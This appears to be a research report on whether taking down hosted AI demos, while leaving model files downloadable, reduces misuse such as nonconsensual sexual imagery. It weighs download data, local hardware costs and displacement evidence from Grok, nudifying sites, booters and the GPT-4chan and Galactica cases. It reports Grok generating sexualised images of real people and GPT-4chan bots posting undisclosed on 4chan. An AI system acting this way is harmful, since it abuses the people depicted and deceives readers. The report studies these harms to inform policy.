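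The average model had about 430 downloads, but the hundred most popular accounted for nearly a tenth of all downloads. The models came from only 2,804 users. About half of these users had uploaded a single model, but one had uploaded 975.

Hawkins and colleagues then examined 15,349 variants of two families of image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They left out rarely used models and judged from each model's name and description whether it was meant to depict an identifiable person. About 2,080 were, and 96% of these depicted women. Models of identifiable people accounted for about 12% of the sample's downloads on Civitai and about 1% on Hugging Face. But models whose names advertised sexual content, usually without naming a person, accounted for about a tenth of the Hugging Face downloads.

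These counts predate Civitai's ban. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face by July 2025, so the 1% figure is probably out of date.

Not all of the nearly 15 million downloads led to sexual images. Some people may have wanted other pictures, such as an actor in a spacesuit. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models as "sexy" and only 0.2% as "nude", but those figures don't show how many downloads led to sexual images, because Civitai's ban on sexual images of real people gave uploaders good reason to avoid explicit tags. Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures with the models, for ethical reasons, so they couldn't check what the models produced.

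The people depicted also differ from those in the decoy requests, only 3.6% of which concerned anyone recognisable. Of the hundred most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 46 depicted people from film and television, 25 depicted musicians, and most of the others depicted internet personalities or adult film performers.

The technology explains much of this contrast. Making a LoRA of a person takes about twenty photographs and some time on a good graphics card, and strangers will download it only if they are interested in that person. An image editor needs one photograph and no training. A LoRA of a colleague may exist on somebody's computer, but it is unlikely to appear in a hub's statistics. The division isn't absolute, since one of the "Celebrity" models depicted an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers. Still, deleting celebrity LoRAs and closing image-editing demos would mostly protect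 different people.

### Comparing downloads with demo runs

Nearly 15 million downloads in just over two years is about 130,000 a week, roughly two hundred times the 655 or so requests to sexualise someone that the decoys received in their one week. This ratio is not a sound basis for comparing the harm from files and demos, because the downloads cover the whole of Civitai and the requests cover a few unknown pages on another site.

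A better sample of demos wouldn't solve the problem, because a demo run is one attempt to make something, while a download lets a person make any number of pictures, including none. Suppose 1,000 people download a LoRA of an actress. If 100 of them each make a hundred nude pictures and the rest never use it for anything sexual, the result is 10,000 abusive images. If all 1,000 only collect the file, the result is zero, but the download count is the same. Download counts also don't measure how many people are involved, since one person may download dozens of LoRAs.

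A prompt also shows what the user wants, which a download often doesn't. The name of a celebrity LoRA at least identifies the person it depicts. A general image editor has no such label, and download counts can't separate people who use it to undress a neighbour from people who use it to restore photographs. *Deepfakes on Demand* therefore leaves out general image editors, which would be the closest substitute for the decoys.

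Download counts from different hubs can be hard to compare. Civitai reports a model's lifetime downloads, while Hugging Face reports only those from the most recent month, and Hawkins and colleagues warn that this difference may make Hugging Face look better than it should.

Download counts also miss people who use a LoRA in Civitai's generator without downloading the file. Civitai runs those jobs and could count them. When a LoRA can be both downloaded and run on the site, the number of users who run it only there would be a far better measure of the demo's reach than total downloads or total jobs alone.

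## How hard is it to run the same model without the demo?

A free demo on a hub's shared GPUs requires almost nothing from its visitors, not even an account. If the hub closes the demo but leaves the weights up, someone who still wants the model can run it in four ways: through another company that hosts it, on a rented GPU, in a desktop application that downloads and runs models, or with their own code. The table's entries on skill and exposure are judgements, not measurements.

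| Route | Hardware | Money | Skill | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another hosted service | Any phone or computer | Often free for light use, then a charge per output | Typing a request | The service can see requests and block the user |
| Rented GPU | Any computer | From about $0.40 an hour | Setting up a remote machine | The rental company has an account and payment details |
| Desktop application | A computer with enough memory | Only the computer and electricity | Installing a program and picking a model that fits | The hub may know who downloaded the file |
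| Own code | A computer with enough memory | Only the computer and electricity | Using programming tools and fixing errors | The hub may know who downloaded the file |

Another hosted service is the closest substitute for a demo, if one exists and accepts the request. According to Solaiman and colleagues, in early 2025 people could use most popular models for free, in limited amounts, on a page run by the developer or a hosting platform. But a visitor who moves from an anonymous Space to a paid service becomes easier to identify.

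Renting a GPU is cheap if the model fits on a small one. At Hugging Face's price of $0.40 an hour, four hours cost $1.60. Getting the model to work on a remote machine is harder, and the renter also needs an account with a cloud company.

Installing a model on one's own computer takes more work at the start than using a hosted demo, but afterwards there is no charge per image and nobody can monitor what the user generates. A hub that gates a download can record who took the file, but not what they did with it.

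Running a model with one's own code takes the most skill. *Efficient, VRAM-Constrained xLM Inference on Clients* (2026), which describes research software for running language models on home computers, lists a graphics driver, a GPU toolkit, build tools and Python among the software's requirements. A programmer will already have most of these, but a beginner could get stuck on any of them. A desktop application can bundle these components so the user never has to deal with them.

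### Small language models

A computer can run a model locally only if it has enough memory to hold the weights. A model's size is usually given in parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. N billion parameters stored at b bits each take up N × b ÷ 8 gigabytes. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running a model takes about 20% more memory than that. Developers commonly publish models at 16 bits per parameter. Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each number less precisely, for example at 8 or 4 bits.

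By this rule, a language model with 8 billion parameters needs about 19 GB at 16 bits but only about 5 GB at 4 bits. Solaiman and colleagues cite an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 as an example of a model that runs on a personal computer. Ganz and Müller (2026) used a much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, in *The Weight Is Over*, a study from Adobe and NVIDIA. It took up about 1.4 GB at 16 bits, which should fit on most recent phones.

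Many people already own enough memory for this. In a November 2026 hardware survey of users of Steam, the PC game store, 41.39% of computers had 16 GB of ordinary memory and 37.38% had 32 GB (Schräer, 2026, *GeForce RTX 5070 ist wieder beliebteste Steam-GPU*). So at least 79% of them could hold the 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, although the model would run slowly without a good graphics card.

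For models this small, closing the demo mainly makes them less convenient to use. The user has to install software but probably doesn't have to buy anything.

### An image editor on a home computer

Image editors are harder to run on your own computer, because they run best on a graphics card with its own memory, and many computers have too little of it. FLUX 3 Image Klein, for example, is an open-weight model that generates and edits pictures. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) lists 5.6 billion parameters and 8-bit and 4-bit versions alongside the full one. At 16 bits, the parameters alone take up about 11 GB. The company says that suitable configurations run on as little as 8 GB of graphics memory, according to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026).

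Ganz and Müller took more detailed measurements of a smaller predecessor, the 4-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2 klein. They ran it at several levels of precision and also replaced its text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into numbers the image model can use, with a much smaller one. The table compares their results with the July 2026 Steam figures for Windows computers, as reported by Krause in *Steam-Umfrage*. The last column adds up the figures for all the listed card sizes that are large enough.

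| Version of FLUX.2 klein | Peak graphics memory | Card needed | Windows computers on Steam with such a card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, original text encoder | 15.1 GB | 16 GB | At least 13% |
| 16-bit, smaller text encoder | 10.6 GB | 12 GB | At least 27% |
| 8-bit, smaller text encoder | 7.2 GB | 8 GB | At least 60% |
| 4-bit, smaller text encoder | 5.7 GB | 8 GB | At least 60% |

Compression therefore raises the share of these computers with enough graphics memory from about an eighth to three-fifths. Fewer can use the compressed versions, because the 4-bit saving depends on Nvidia's latest generation of cards and many 8 GB cards are older. Ganz and Müller measured memory use only for pictures made from text. Editing a photograph probably takes somewhat more, since the model has to process the photograph too.

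The developer estimates slightly less for the uncompressed model, about 13 GB, in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]*. The newer FLUX 3 model has 1.6 billion more parameters, which adds about 3 GB at 16 bits. If its text encoder is as large as the old one, the full version would need around 18 GB, and only 2% or 3% of the Windows computers have a graphics card with that much memory.

Compression reduces image quality somewhat. Ganz and Müller scored how closely the compressed model's pictures matched those from the 16-bit version, where 1 is a perfect match. The 8-bit version scored 0.96 and the 4-bit version 0.92, with more variation from prompt to prompt. The difference would matter less to someone who wants to humiliate a classmate than it might to a designer, since the picture only has to be recognisable.

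The ownership figures are less certain than the memory measurements. In the November survey, the share of all systems with 16 GB of graphics memory fell by 9.28 percentage points in a month, to 17.7%. Schräer suspects a recording error, and *Steam Hardware Survey* (Judd, 2026) suggests a sampling error or a change in how Steam detects memory. Notebookcheck reported earlier in the year that Valve had acknowledged faults in how it reports graphics memory.

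The July total also doesn't match its platform figures. Systems with 16 GB made up 25.90% of the total, but only 11.03% of Windows systems and 16.33% of Linux systems. Krause attributes the gap to Macs, 39.34% of which had 16 GB, but doesn't find a full explanation. Macs made up only 2.32% of all systems, so the weighted average of the three platforms should be about 12%. The table uses the Windows breakdown instead of the November total to avoid this discrepancy.

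Even accurate Steam figures would overstate what most households own, because people who play PC games are more likely than others to have bought a graphics card. Many visitors to a demo may have only a phone or a basic laptop.

### Cards that are too small

People whose graphics cards have too little memory for the model can keep part of it in the computer's ordinary memory and copy each layer to the card when it is needed. This technique, called weight streaming, doesn't change the model's output, and it causes no delay if each layer arrives before the card has finished with the previous one. Ganz and Müller express this condition as λ ≥ 1, where λ = L × M ÷ W, L is the time between one calculation and the next, M is the transfer speed and W is the size of a layer. A slower card spends longer on each layer, which leaves more time to fetch the next, so the owners of weaker cards lose the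 least speed by streaming.

On a 12 GB card, streaming cut the peak memory of the 16-bit model with the smaller text encoder to 6.7 GB and made each step only 3% slower. Without the smaller encoder, the model overflowed the card's memory at the higher settings and ran about forty times slower. A user therefore needs the right combination of settings as well as the right card, and has to either know which settings to use or have software that chooses them well.

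The larger open editors are much harder to run. *ExpressEdit* (2026) reports that Qwen Image Edit and FLUX.2 dev each need more than 50 GB of graphics memory without quantisation, and that an edit took over two minutes on three professional GPUs. NVIDIA says that FLUX.2 requires 64 GB even in a memory-saving mode, and that an 8-bit version cuts the requirement by 40%. If that cut applies to the 64 GB, the model still needs about 38 GB, more than any card in the Steam figures has.

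A free Space with 48 GB of GPU memory can therefore run models that hardly anyone could run at home without streaming or heavy compression. But a person who wants one abusive picture doesn't need that particular model. If a smaller image-editing model can also produce the picture, the difficulty of running the same model overstates how hard it is to get a similar result.

### Language models with a trillion parameters

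The largest open-weight language models have around a trillion parameters. By the same rule, running one takes about 1,200 GB of memory at 8 bits and 600 GB at 4 bits. Solaiman and colleagues put the price of an H200, a data-centre GPU with 141 GB of memory, at roughly $32,000 in early 2025. The GPUs alone would therefore cost about $288,000 for the 8-bit version and $160,000 for the 4-bit one. These estimates are in line with the paper's figure for DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters and a recommended setup of eight H200s, or $256,000 before the cost of a server.

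Streaming doesn't let a typical home computer run such a model. The software for *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) keeps only two blocks of the model on the graphics card at a time, so the larger version uses no more graphics memory than the smaller one. But the computer must still hold all the weights, plus working copies, in ordinary memory. The trillion-parameter model would need nearly nineteen times the memory of a 32 GB computer. An enthusiast could buy a workstation with that much ordinary memory and put up with slow answers, but few people who lose a demo would do so.

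Renting GPUs spreads the cost over time. Hugging Face charges $23.50 an hour for a machine with eight large GPUs, and a trillion-parameter model probably needs a more expensive one. A company or a well-funded criminal group could afford that for days at a time, but it is a lot per hour for an individual, who would also need the skill to split a model across several GPUs.

Hosted inference is far cheaper. In early 2025, DeepSeek v3 cost $1.10 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the $256,000 for the GPUs would have bought about 230 billion tokens. Very few users could justify the hardware unless they needed privacy, control or an enormous volume of text.

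In practice, most people can use the largest models only through hosted inference, so a provider's decision to serve one matters more to them than the availability of its weights. If no provider serves the model, people can still download the weights, but hardly any of them can run it.

Once a model's weights are public, any company with enough GPUs can offer it, so one provider's refusal ends hosted access only if all the others refuse too.

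### What is lowering the cost

The requirements for running a model at home have recently fallen, mainly because the software has improved. Better home hardware explains little of the change. Krause notes that manufacturers released hardly any new desktop gaming cards in the first seven months of 2026 because they were directing capacity towards AI products, and that rising memory prices probably put buyers off.

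Of the things that make a model easier to run without the demo, compression has the best-measured effect. Making a good compressed model takes expertise, but once one person publishes the smaller file, others can use it without that expertise. Black Forest Labs released its 8-bit and 4-bit versions on the same day as the full model, so users didn't have to wait for a hobbyist to make them.

Desktop applications spread other improvements in the same way. NVIDIA worked with the makers of a popular one to improve its weight streaming, and users could then run larger models without knowing how the technique works. Such applications probably lower the skill barrier more than compression does, but there is much less data on how well beginners cope with them.

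Coding agents, AI systems that write and run commands on the user's computer, may make it even easier to run a model without the demo. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that deploying an open model without a ready-made interface took technical knowledge, from preparing the software environment to configuring the model. A coding agent can now do much of this work. Installing a published model is a small job compared with the software projects that agents complete in 2026. An agent can also check how much memory a graphics card has, pick a compressed version of the model that fits, and work through error messages that would have made a beginner give up.

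This is an inference from what agents can do in general. A trial that timed beginners installing an image model, with and without an agent, would test it directly. The effect should be largest for rented GPUs and for running one's own code, which used to take the most skill, and smaller for desktop applications, which are already fairly simple. Agents don't make memory cheaper, so a trillion-parameter model is still too expensive to run at home.

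Many agents are hosted services, and their operators could refuse to help someone who says they want to make fake nudes of a colleague. But a request to install a general image editor looks the same whatever the user plans to do with it.

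## Does friction reduce misuse or only move it?

Switching off a demo while leaving the files up adds friction, meaning that misuse requires more time, money, skill or exposure. Some of the people misusing the demo will give up, and the rest will move to another route, which is known as displacement.

### How many people give up

Imagine that we could measure all these costs on a single scale. Let F(c) be the share of would-be misusers who are unwilling to bear a cost of c. If using the demo costs c1, the share who use it is 1 − F(c1). If the cheapest remaining route costs c2, removing the demo stops the people who would bear c1 but not c2. As a share of the demo's misusers, they come to:

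(F(c2) − F(c1)) ÷ (1 − F(c1))

Suppose there are 10,000 would-be misusers, and 20% of them won't bother to use even a free demo. The other 8,000 use the demo until the hub removes it. The table shows how many of them then give up, depending on the easiest route left. All the numbers are invented.

| Cheapest remaining route | F(c2) | People who give up | Share of the demo's misusers | Harm per remaining person that would cancel the gain |
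|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another free site | 28% | 800 | 10% | 1.1 times as much |
| A paid site | 50% | 3,000 | 37.5% | 1.6 times as much |
| Installing the model | 92% | 7,200 | 90% | 10 times as much |

Whether switching off a demo reduces misuse depends on how much harder the next-easiest route is. Having to install the model may put off nine people in ten, but that hardly matters if another website offers the same thing.

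The share of people who give up can also differ from the reduction in harm. Suppose the next route is a paid site, so 3,000 people stop and 5,000 carry on. The people who stop are probably the least committed. If they had made one picture each and the others five, removing the demo would stop 38% of the people but prevent only 11% of the pictures (3,000 out of 28,000).

Total harm could rise. Suppose instead that all 8,000 people made two requests each and the demo refused half of them, so it produced 8,000 pictures. If the 5,000 who move on make the same two requests on a site with no controls, they get 10,000 pictures. But a site that charges for each picture gives people a reason to make fewer.

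The formula treats F as fixed, but a warning may make more people unwilling to misuse a model, and publicity may do the reverse. The effort needed to take the next route also drops once people learn where else to go, so an effect that looks large in the first week may fade.

### Restricting Grok on X

The closest large-scale case is Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, which also owns the social network X. From December 2025, X users could reply to somebody's photograph and ask Grok to edit it, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. As Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, making and spreading this kind of image used to take four steps (finding a tool, getting a photograph, generating the picture and posting it), which Grok reduced to one.

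On 31 December, Elon Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before and over 4.4 million in the nine days after, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The feature was already free, so publicity and imitation probably explain most of this fourteenfold increase.

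Estimates of how many of these images were sexual vary with the definition and the period. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to analyse 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of the full set, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 and estimated that 65%, or about three million, were sexualised. Its estimate included men and children, and counted pictures of anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies more than 23,000 in total. None of these figures is a count of NCII, since some users may have asked for edits of their own pictures.

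Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour from Grok over one day in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that five other leading sites for such material averaged 79 an hour. The comparison probably exaggerates Grok's share of the problem, because outsiders can't count images that a site returns privately to its customers.

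Around 9 January, X then limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced technical measures to stop users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

Conger and colleagues report that the first restriction significantly reduced the number of images. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), verified users generated 22% of the images before the restriction and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had carried on at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the total would have fallen by 78%.

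The share of images showing people in minimal attire also fell, from about half in late December to below 10% by 13–14 January. Combined with the 78% fall, that would mean about 96% fewer such images on X. The calculation is rough, but a large fall on X itself seems hard to doubt.

Friction's contribution to the fall is much harder to estimate. A subscription charge would reduce the number of images, but it wouldn't obviously change the share that were sexual, unless paying users wanted different things. AI Forensics takes the lower share as a sign that X had added safeguards. If so, a filter was already operating before X announced the second restriction. A hub that switches off a demo doesn't add a filter to the sites its users move to.

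Some people kept generating sexualised images of real people despite both restrictions. Fontana and colleagues collected a sample of public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March. They used an AI model and then a human reviewer to examine 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image. In 1,526 of them (3.05%), a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had produced one. The figure falls to 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

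The earlier figures of about 50% cover any image that met a broad visual definition, while the 3% from Fontana and colleagues covers only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled. The difference therefore doesn't show that abuse fell. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions, and they say they can't tell whether abuse rose or fell.

Their data on users is more useful for judging the effect of friction. The 1,526 cases came from 839 people, most of whom appeared only once. But 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20%, or about 34 cases each. This concentration would be expected if friction deters casual users but not committed ones, although misuse might have been just as concentrated before.

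People who lost access on X could also easily switch to the separate Grok app, which Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports still made pictures without a subscription. AI Forensics found far more explicit material on Grok's app and website than on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. Months later, WIRED was still finding explicit images of real women that people had made with xAI's image generator, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

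None of these sources measured how many people moved from X to the app. People who moved probably caused a different kind of harm. On X, Grok posted the picture under the woman's own photograph, where her followers could see it, but a picture made in the app reaches them only if someone shares it. A Hugging Face Space also returns its picture only to the visitor, so closing a Space would not bring the benefit that X got from ending instant publication.

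### Nudifying websites

For someone who wants to undress a person in a photograph, the next option after a hub's demo is probably a website built for that purpose. In *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification*, Gibson, Butler and colleagues (2025) summarise their study of twenty such sites as they stood in August 2024. The average price was $0.64 an image. The cheapest images cost six cents, or nothing if the user watched adverts, and some images arrived in about fifteen seconds.

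The sites also required little skill or exposure. Four never asked customers to log in, even to buy credits, and twelve accepted a Google login. Customers could pay through familiar card and payment services or in cryptocurrency. None of the twenty checked whether the person in the photograph had consented. Gibson and colleagues contrast the $0.64 with an average of $87.50 for a commissioned video on MrDeepFakes, a forum for sexual deepfakes that has since closed. Part of that gap reflects the difference between a video and a still picture, but commissioning a video also meant finding the forum and dealing with a stranger.

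These sites bring c2 close to c1. An anonymous visitor to a free Space would have to spend about sixty cents or watch some adverts, and perhaps give an email address, to use one of them instead. That might put off a teenager without a bank card, or a curious person who doesn't want a nudifying site on a card statement, but it would put off few people who had already decided to make a nudified image.

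Nudifying sites also advertise for customers. Some pay people up to half the revenue from each customer they refer, and several sell access to their software so buyers can open a site under their own brand. If one site closes, others can replace it quickly, much as users copied banned models from Civitai to Hugging Face.

Traffic to these sites has held up. Indicator, a news site that tracks them, reports that ten leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Visits to one site's main address had more than doubled. Indicator also found at least 9,156 adverts for such tools on Facebook and Instagram since 10 September, bringing its total for the year to more than 25,000. The visits suggest that anyone looking for a substitute would have little trouble finding one, although they don't measure how many people used the sites or how many images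 they made.

The sites' dependence on other companies is also a weakness. Six of the ten let visitors log in with a Google account, and five of the leading sites used services from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. If such companies withdrew their services, the nudifying sites would become harder to find and use, so removing a hub's demo would stop more people.

### The closure of MrDeepFakes

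MrDeepFakes shut down in May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing intimate images without consent. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied whether its activity moved to three other forums. For each forum, they built a "synthetic control" by weighting the site's other pornographic sections so that their combined activity closely matched the deepfake section's before the two events. They treated any later gap between the deepfake section and its control as the effect of those events.

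On the first site, whose name Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro withhold, the deepfake section received 737 more posts a week than its control and gained 111 more new contributors. On the second, posts tagged "AI-generated" rose by about 103 a week, but those tagged "Fakes" and "Celebrities" showed no significant change. The third, a request board on the anonymous message site 4chan, received about 3,294 more posts a week than its control. The researchers read 1,000 of the posts that opened threads there and classed 86% as requests for sexual deepfakes.

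They conclude that activity moved and did not shrink. But the rise on the first site began in mid-March, well before either event. It was also too large to come only from people leaving MrDeepFakes, which had received 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. AI image tools were improving and spreading throughout the study, and the other pornographic sections would not have shared in that growth. Some of the apparent displacement is therefore probably new demand.

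The study is still strong evidence that closing a well-known site would not reduce the activity overall. But it is weaker evidence about hub demos, because members of a forum have already chosen to join a community built around deepfakes. Someone who tries an image editor once on impulse may be easier to deter.

### Attacks for hire

Police action against attack-for-hire websites has a longer record. These sites, known as booters, charge customers $10 to $20 a month to knock targets offline by flooding them with traffic. Many customers are young and use booters against opponents in online games.

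The parallel with demos is close because the code stayed public after police closed the booter services. The source code of many booters has leaked, and in September 2016 the author of Mirai, a program that hijacks devices to carry out denial-of-service attacks, published its code on a hacking forum.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, counted attacks through decoy servers that booters tried to use as relays. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for seasons and a rising trend, and looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's estimate. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied two later operations by combining several sets of attack records with visits to seized sites.

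| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its section for booters, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police take down the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | About six weeks at most |
| Police seize 13 addresses, May 2023 | Minimal | |

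Closing one site, even the largest, had a brief effect. Closing many at once worked better, and so did closing the forum where customers compared them. The forum closed soon after arrests and a leak of a customer database, so those events may explain part of the effect. Still, the result suggests that making a service harder to find can matter as much as removing it, which is relevant to a hub whose search page leads people to undressing tools.

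Collier and colleagues looked for drops first and then matched them to events, which tends to pick out large effects. They note that *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) measured a smaller fall after the December 2018 operation, possibly because it covered a shorter period and ignored seasonal changes. Kopp and colleagues also found that one seized booter had a new address among the web's million most popular within three days.

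Vu and colleagues found both deterrence and displacement. About half of the 48 booters seized in December 2022 came back, typically within a day, but the returning sites had lost 80–90% of their visitors. Since attacks fell by only 20–40%, many customers had probably gone to competitors. Of the internet addresses that tried to reach a seized site, about three-quarters tried only one and the rest tried several, which suggests that many customers didn't immediately know of an alternative.

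Even a small change in how people pay can put many of them off. Collier and colleagues cite work by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy on a booter that lost access to PayPal. Only 11% of its PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin. Some of the others may have used PayPal at another booter, so the change stopped at most 89% of them.

From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people in the UK who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing, while those on US targets grew faster than before. UK growth resumed a few months after the adverts ended. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds and did not shut down any booters. It seems to have raised F, the share of people unwilling to go ahead.

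One hub switching off a demo will probably stop a smaller share of misuse than the police operations did, which cut attacks by about a third for ten weeks. Those operations hit many services across much of the booter market at once and came with arrests or warnings, whereas a hub usually acts alone and threatens nobody. Building a booter also takes servers or hijacked devices in addition to code, while someone with a suitable computer can run a small image model straight from its files.

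### Suicide prevention

The best-known evidence that friction can prevent harm rather than move it comes from suicide prevention, where making a method harder to reach is called "means restriction". Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, studied Britain's gradual removal of carbon monoxide from its household gas supply. Domestic gas accounted for more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales in 1963 and almost none by 1975. Annual suicides by all methods fell from 5,714 to 3,693 (35%) over the same period, while they rose in most other European countries.

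The total number of suicides fell by nearly as much as the number of gas suicides in 1963, which would not have happened if everyone had turned to another method. The study compares one country before and after a slow change, so other causes may have contributed, but the result is hard to explain unless many people did not look for a substitute.

People who would misuse a demo on impulse may likewise give up when the easiest route closes, even if others exist. The analogy is weaker in other respects. A suicidal crisis often passes, so a delay can save a life, whereas someone who wants to humiliate a classmate may still want to next week. Many of the alternative methods were less deadly than gas, so even people who switched were more likely to survive, but someone who switches from a hub's demo to a nudifying site gets a picture that is at least as harmful. Britain also changed the gas in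 every home, while a hub can remove only its own demos.

### Honest users and hidden misuse

Friction also affects honest users, and the same formula applies to them with their own values of F, c1 and c2. Closing a general image editor may hinder most of them less than it hinders misusers, because ordinary edits are easier to get elsewhere than edits that undress people. Closing a demo that transcribes a rarely supported language would probably hinder honest users more than misusers, because the demo may have no free substitute.

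Moving misuse can also hide it. Researchers could measure the abuse on X within days because Grok posted its pictures publicly, and several governments opened investigations. Indicator quotes a Telegram user who complained that people using Grok under girls' posts would ruin it for others, and that it "should be done in private groups". Pictures made with hub demos were never public, and few authors monitor the demos, so moving misuse off the hubs would hide less.

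Friction is most likely to reduce misuse if most misusers are casual, and some evidence suggests they are. Most of the people in the Grok sample appeared only once, and many booter customers seem to have known only one site. Friction does less when people can easily switch to a substitute, and for undressing pictures they can do so very easily. A hub that closes such a demo on its own probably stops a minority of its misusers and sends the rest elsewhere. More would stop if other hubs, payment companies and advertisers acted too, because each closure makes the next route harder to use. A hub that measures only the effect of its own closure will therefore underestimate what it could contribute to a wider effort.

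## What happened when a demo or the files were taken down?

Since 2022, Hugging Face, Meta, Stanford University and Google have each switched off a demo while leaving at least part of the model available, and Civitai has deleted files that users then copied to another hub. Nobody seems to have counted misuse before and after any of these removals, so we can't tell from them how much misuse a removal prevents. They are better evidence of why organisations switch demos off and how quickly other people restore what was removed.

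### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a large YouTube channel, released a video about GPT-4chan. Kilcher had made the model by further training GPT-J, an existing open language model, on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. Bots running the model then wrote over 30,000 posts on the same board in a few days, without revealing that they were bots. According to The Gradient (2022), an online AI magazine, Kilcher published the weights on Hugging Face, where the model's page also had a widget. Kilcher also released code for running the model on a server and set up a separate website where anyone could talk to it.

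Three days later Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, answered critics in *Decision to Post*, a discussion opened by KCramer on the model's page. He wrote that Hugging Face had decided to keep the files on two conditions. The page and the video had to warn clearly about the model's problems, and the widget had to be off "in order not to make it easier to use the model". According to Gorwa and Veale, the second condition also covered the site's one-click deployment features. Delangue thought the files could help researchers study the hateful parts of the web that already end up in other models' training data.

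Critics in the thread replied that Hugging Face had restricted the wrong form of access. One argued that the widget's output mattered far less than the volume of text that someone with the files could generate and post automatically. They had a strong case, because Kilcher's bots had written their posts before the model had a public page, so the best-known misuse hadn't involved the widget. Turning off the widget also left Kilcher's own website running, which Hugging Face didn't control. Kilcher challenged critics to name a harm that people couldn't already cause with GPT-J or the older GPT-2.

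Another commenter noted that people had already downloaded the model over a thousand times, and urged Hugging Face to remove the weights. The company rushed out a gating feature it had been working on, applied it to GPT-4chan, and soon afterwards blocked access completely. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, also reports that the company disabled the widget before the downloads. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face said that Kilcher had contacted the company before the release, and that it should probably have asked him to wait until it had stronger guardrails.

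By then the model had over 1,400 downloads, most of them from before the gating. Several people had posted copies elsewhere, and when a user in the thread complained of losing access, another replied with links to a full set of the files. Imitations later appeared on Hugging Face. In 2025 one user uploaded a newer model trained on 4chan posts and let anyone download the files. Another developer published a "re-implementation" of GPT-4chan but restricts access to researchers and safety teams whose credentials it can verify.

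The reversal shows only that Hugging Face came to think switching off the widget was too weak a step for this model. It doesn't prove that the step was ineffective, because the widget alone was off for about two weeks at most, and nobody measured what people did with the model during that time. Hugging Face also had no content policy for such a case, faced heavy public criticism, and acquired a new tool, gating, halfway through the argument.

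That judgement doesn't transfer easily to image editors, because a single picture from a demo can do serious harm.

### Galactica

Five months later, on 17 November 2022, Meta took down a demo of its language model Galactica because of the text it generated. The demo had been online for three days. Galactica was trained on material that included 48 million scientific papers, and the demo was meant to summarise research, solve equations and write articles. Academics quickly found that its output included fabrications. Vice reported that it cited papers that didn't exist and credited them to real researchers. It also returned nothing for queries such as "racism" and "AIDS", probably because of an automatic filter. Meta said that the models were still available to researchers.

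The demo's settings were partly to blame, according to Ross Taylor, who led the project. He told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that the team had raised the model's temperature, a setting that controls how varied its output is, to 0.7 for the demo. This improved the prose but made the citations less accurate. People who ran the files themselves could choose a lower setting, so the demo may have made the model look less reliable than it was.

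Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that people had expected a finished product that could write their papers for them, and that Meta withdrew the demo to protect people from being misled into using it. This reason is consistent with leaving the files up, since a researcher who installs an experimental model is more likely to expect mistakes.

Embarrassment would also explain the decision, though, and there are signs of it. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, posted that it was no longer possible "to have some fun by casually misusing it", which sounds more annoyed than worried. In an account quoted by Willison (2023), Taylor said that an overstretched team of eight had released the demo "without checks". Taylor also told Lambert that the true reasons for the removal would astonish people, but wasn't sure about being free to discuss them. Cost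 is an unlikely motive, because Meta is a large company and the demo had been up for only three days.

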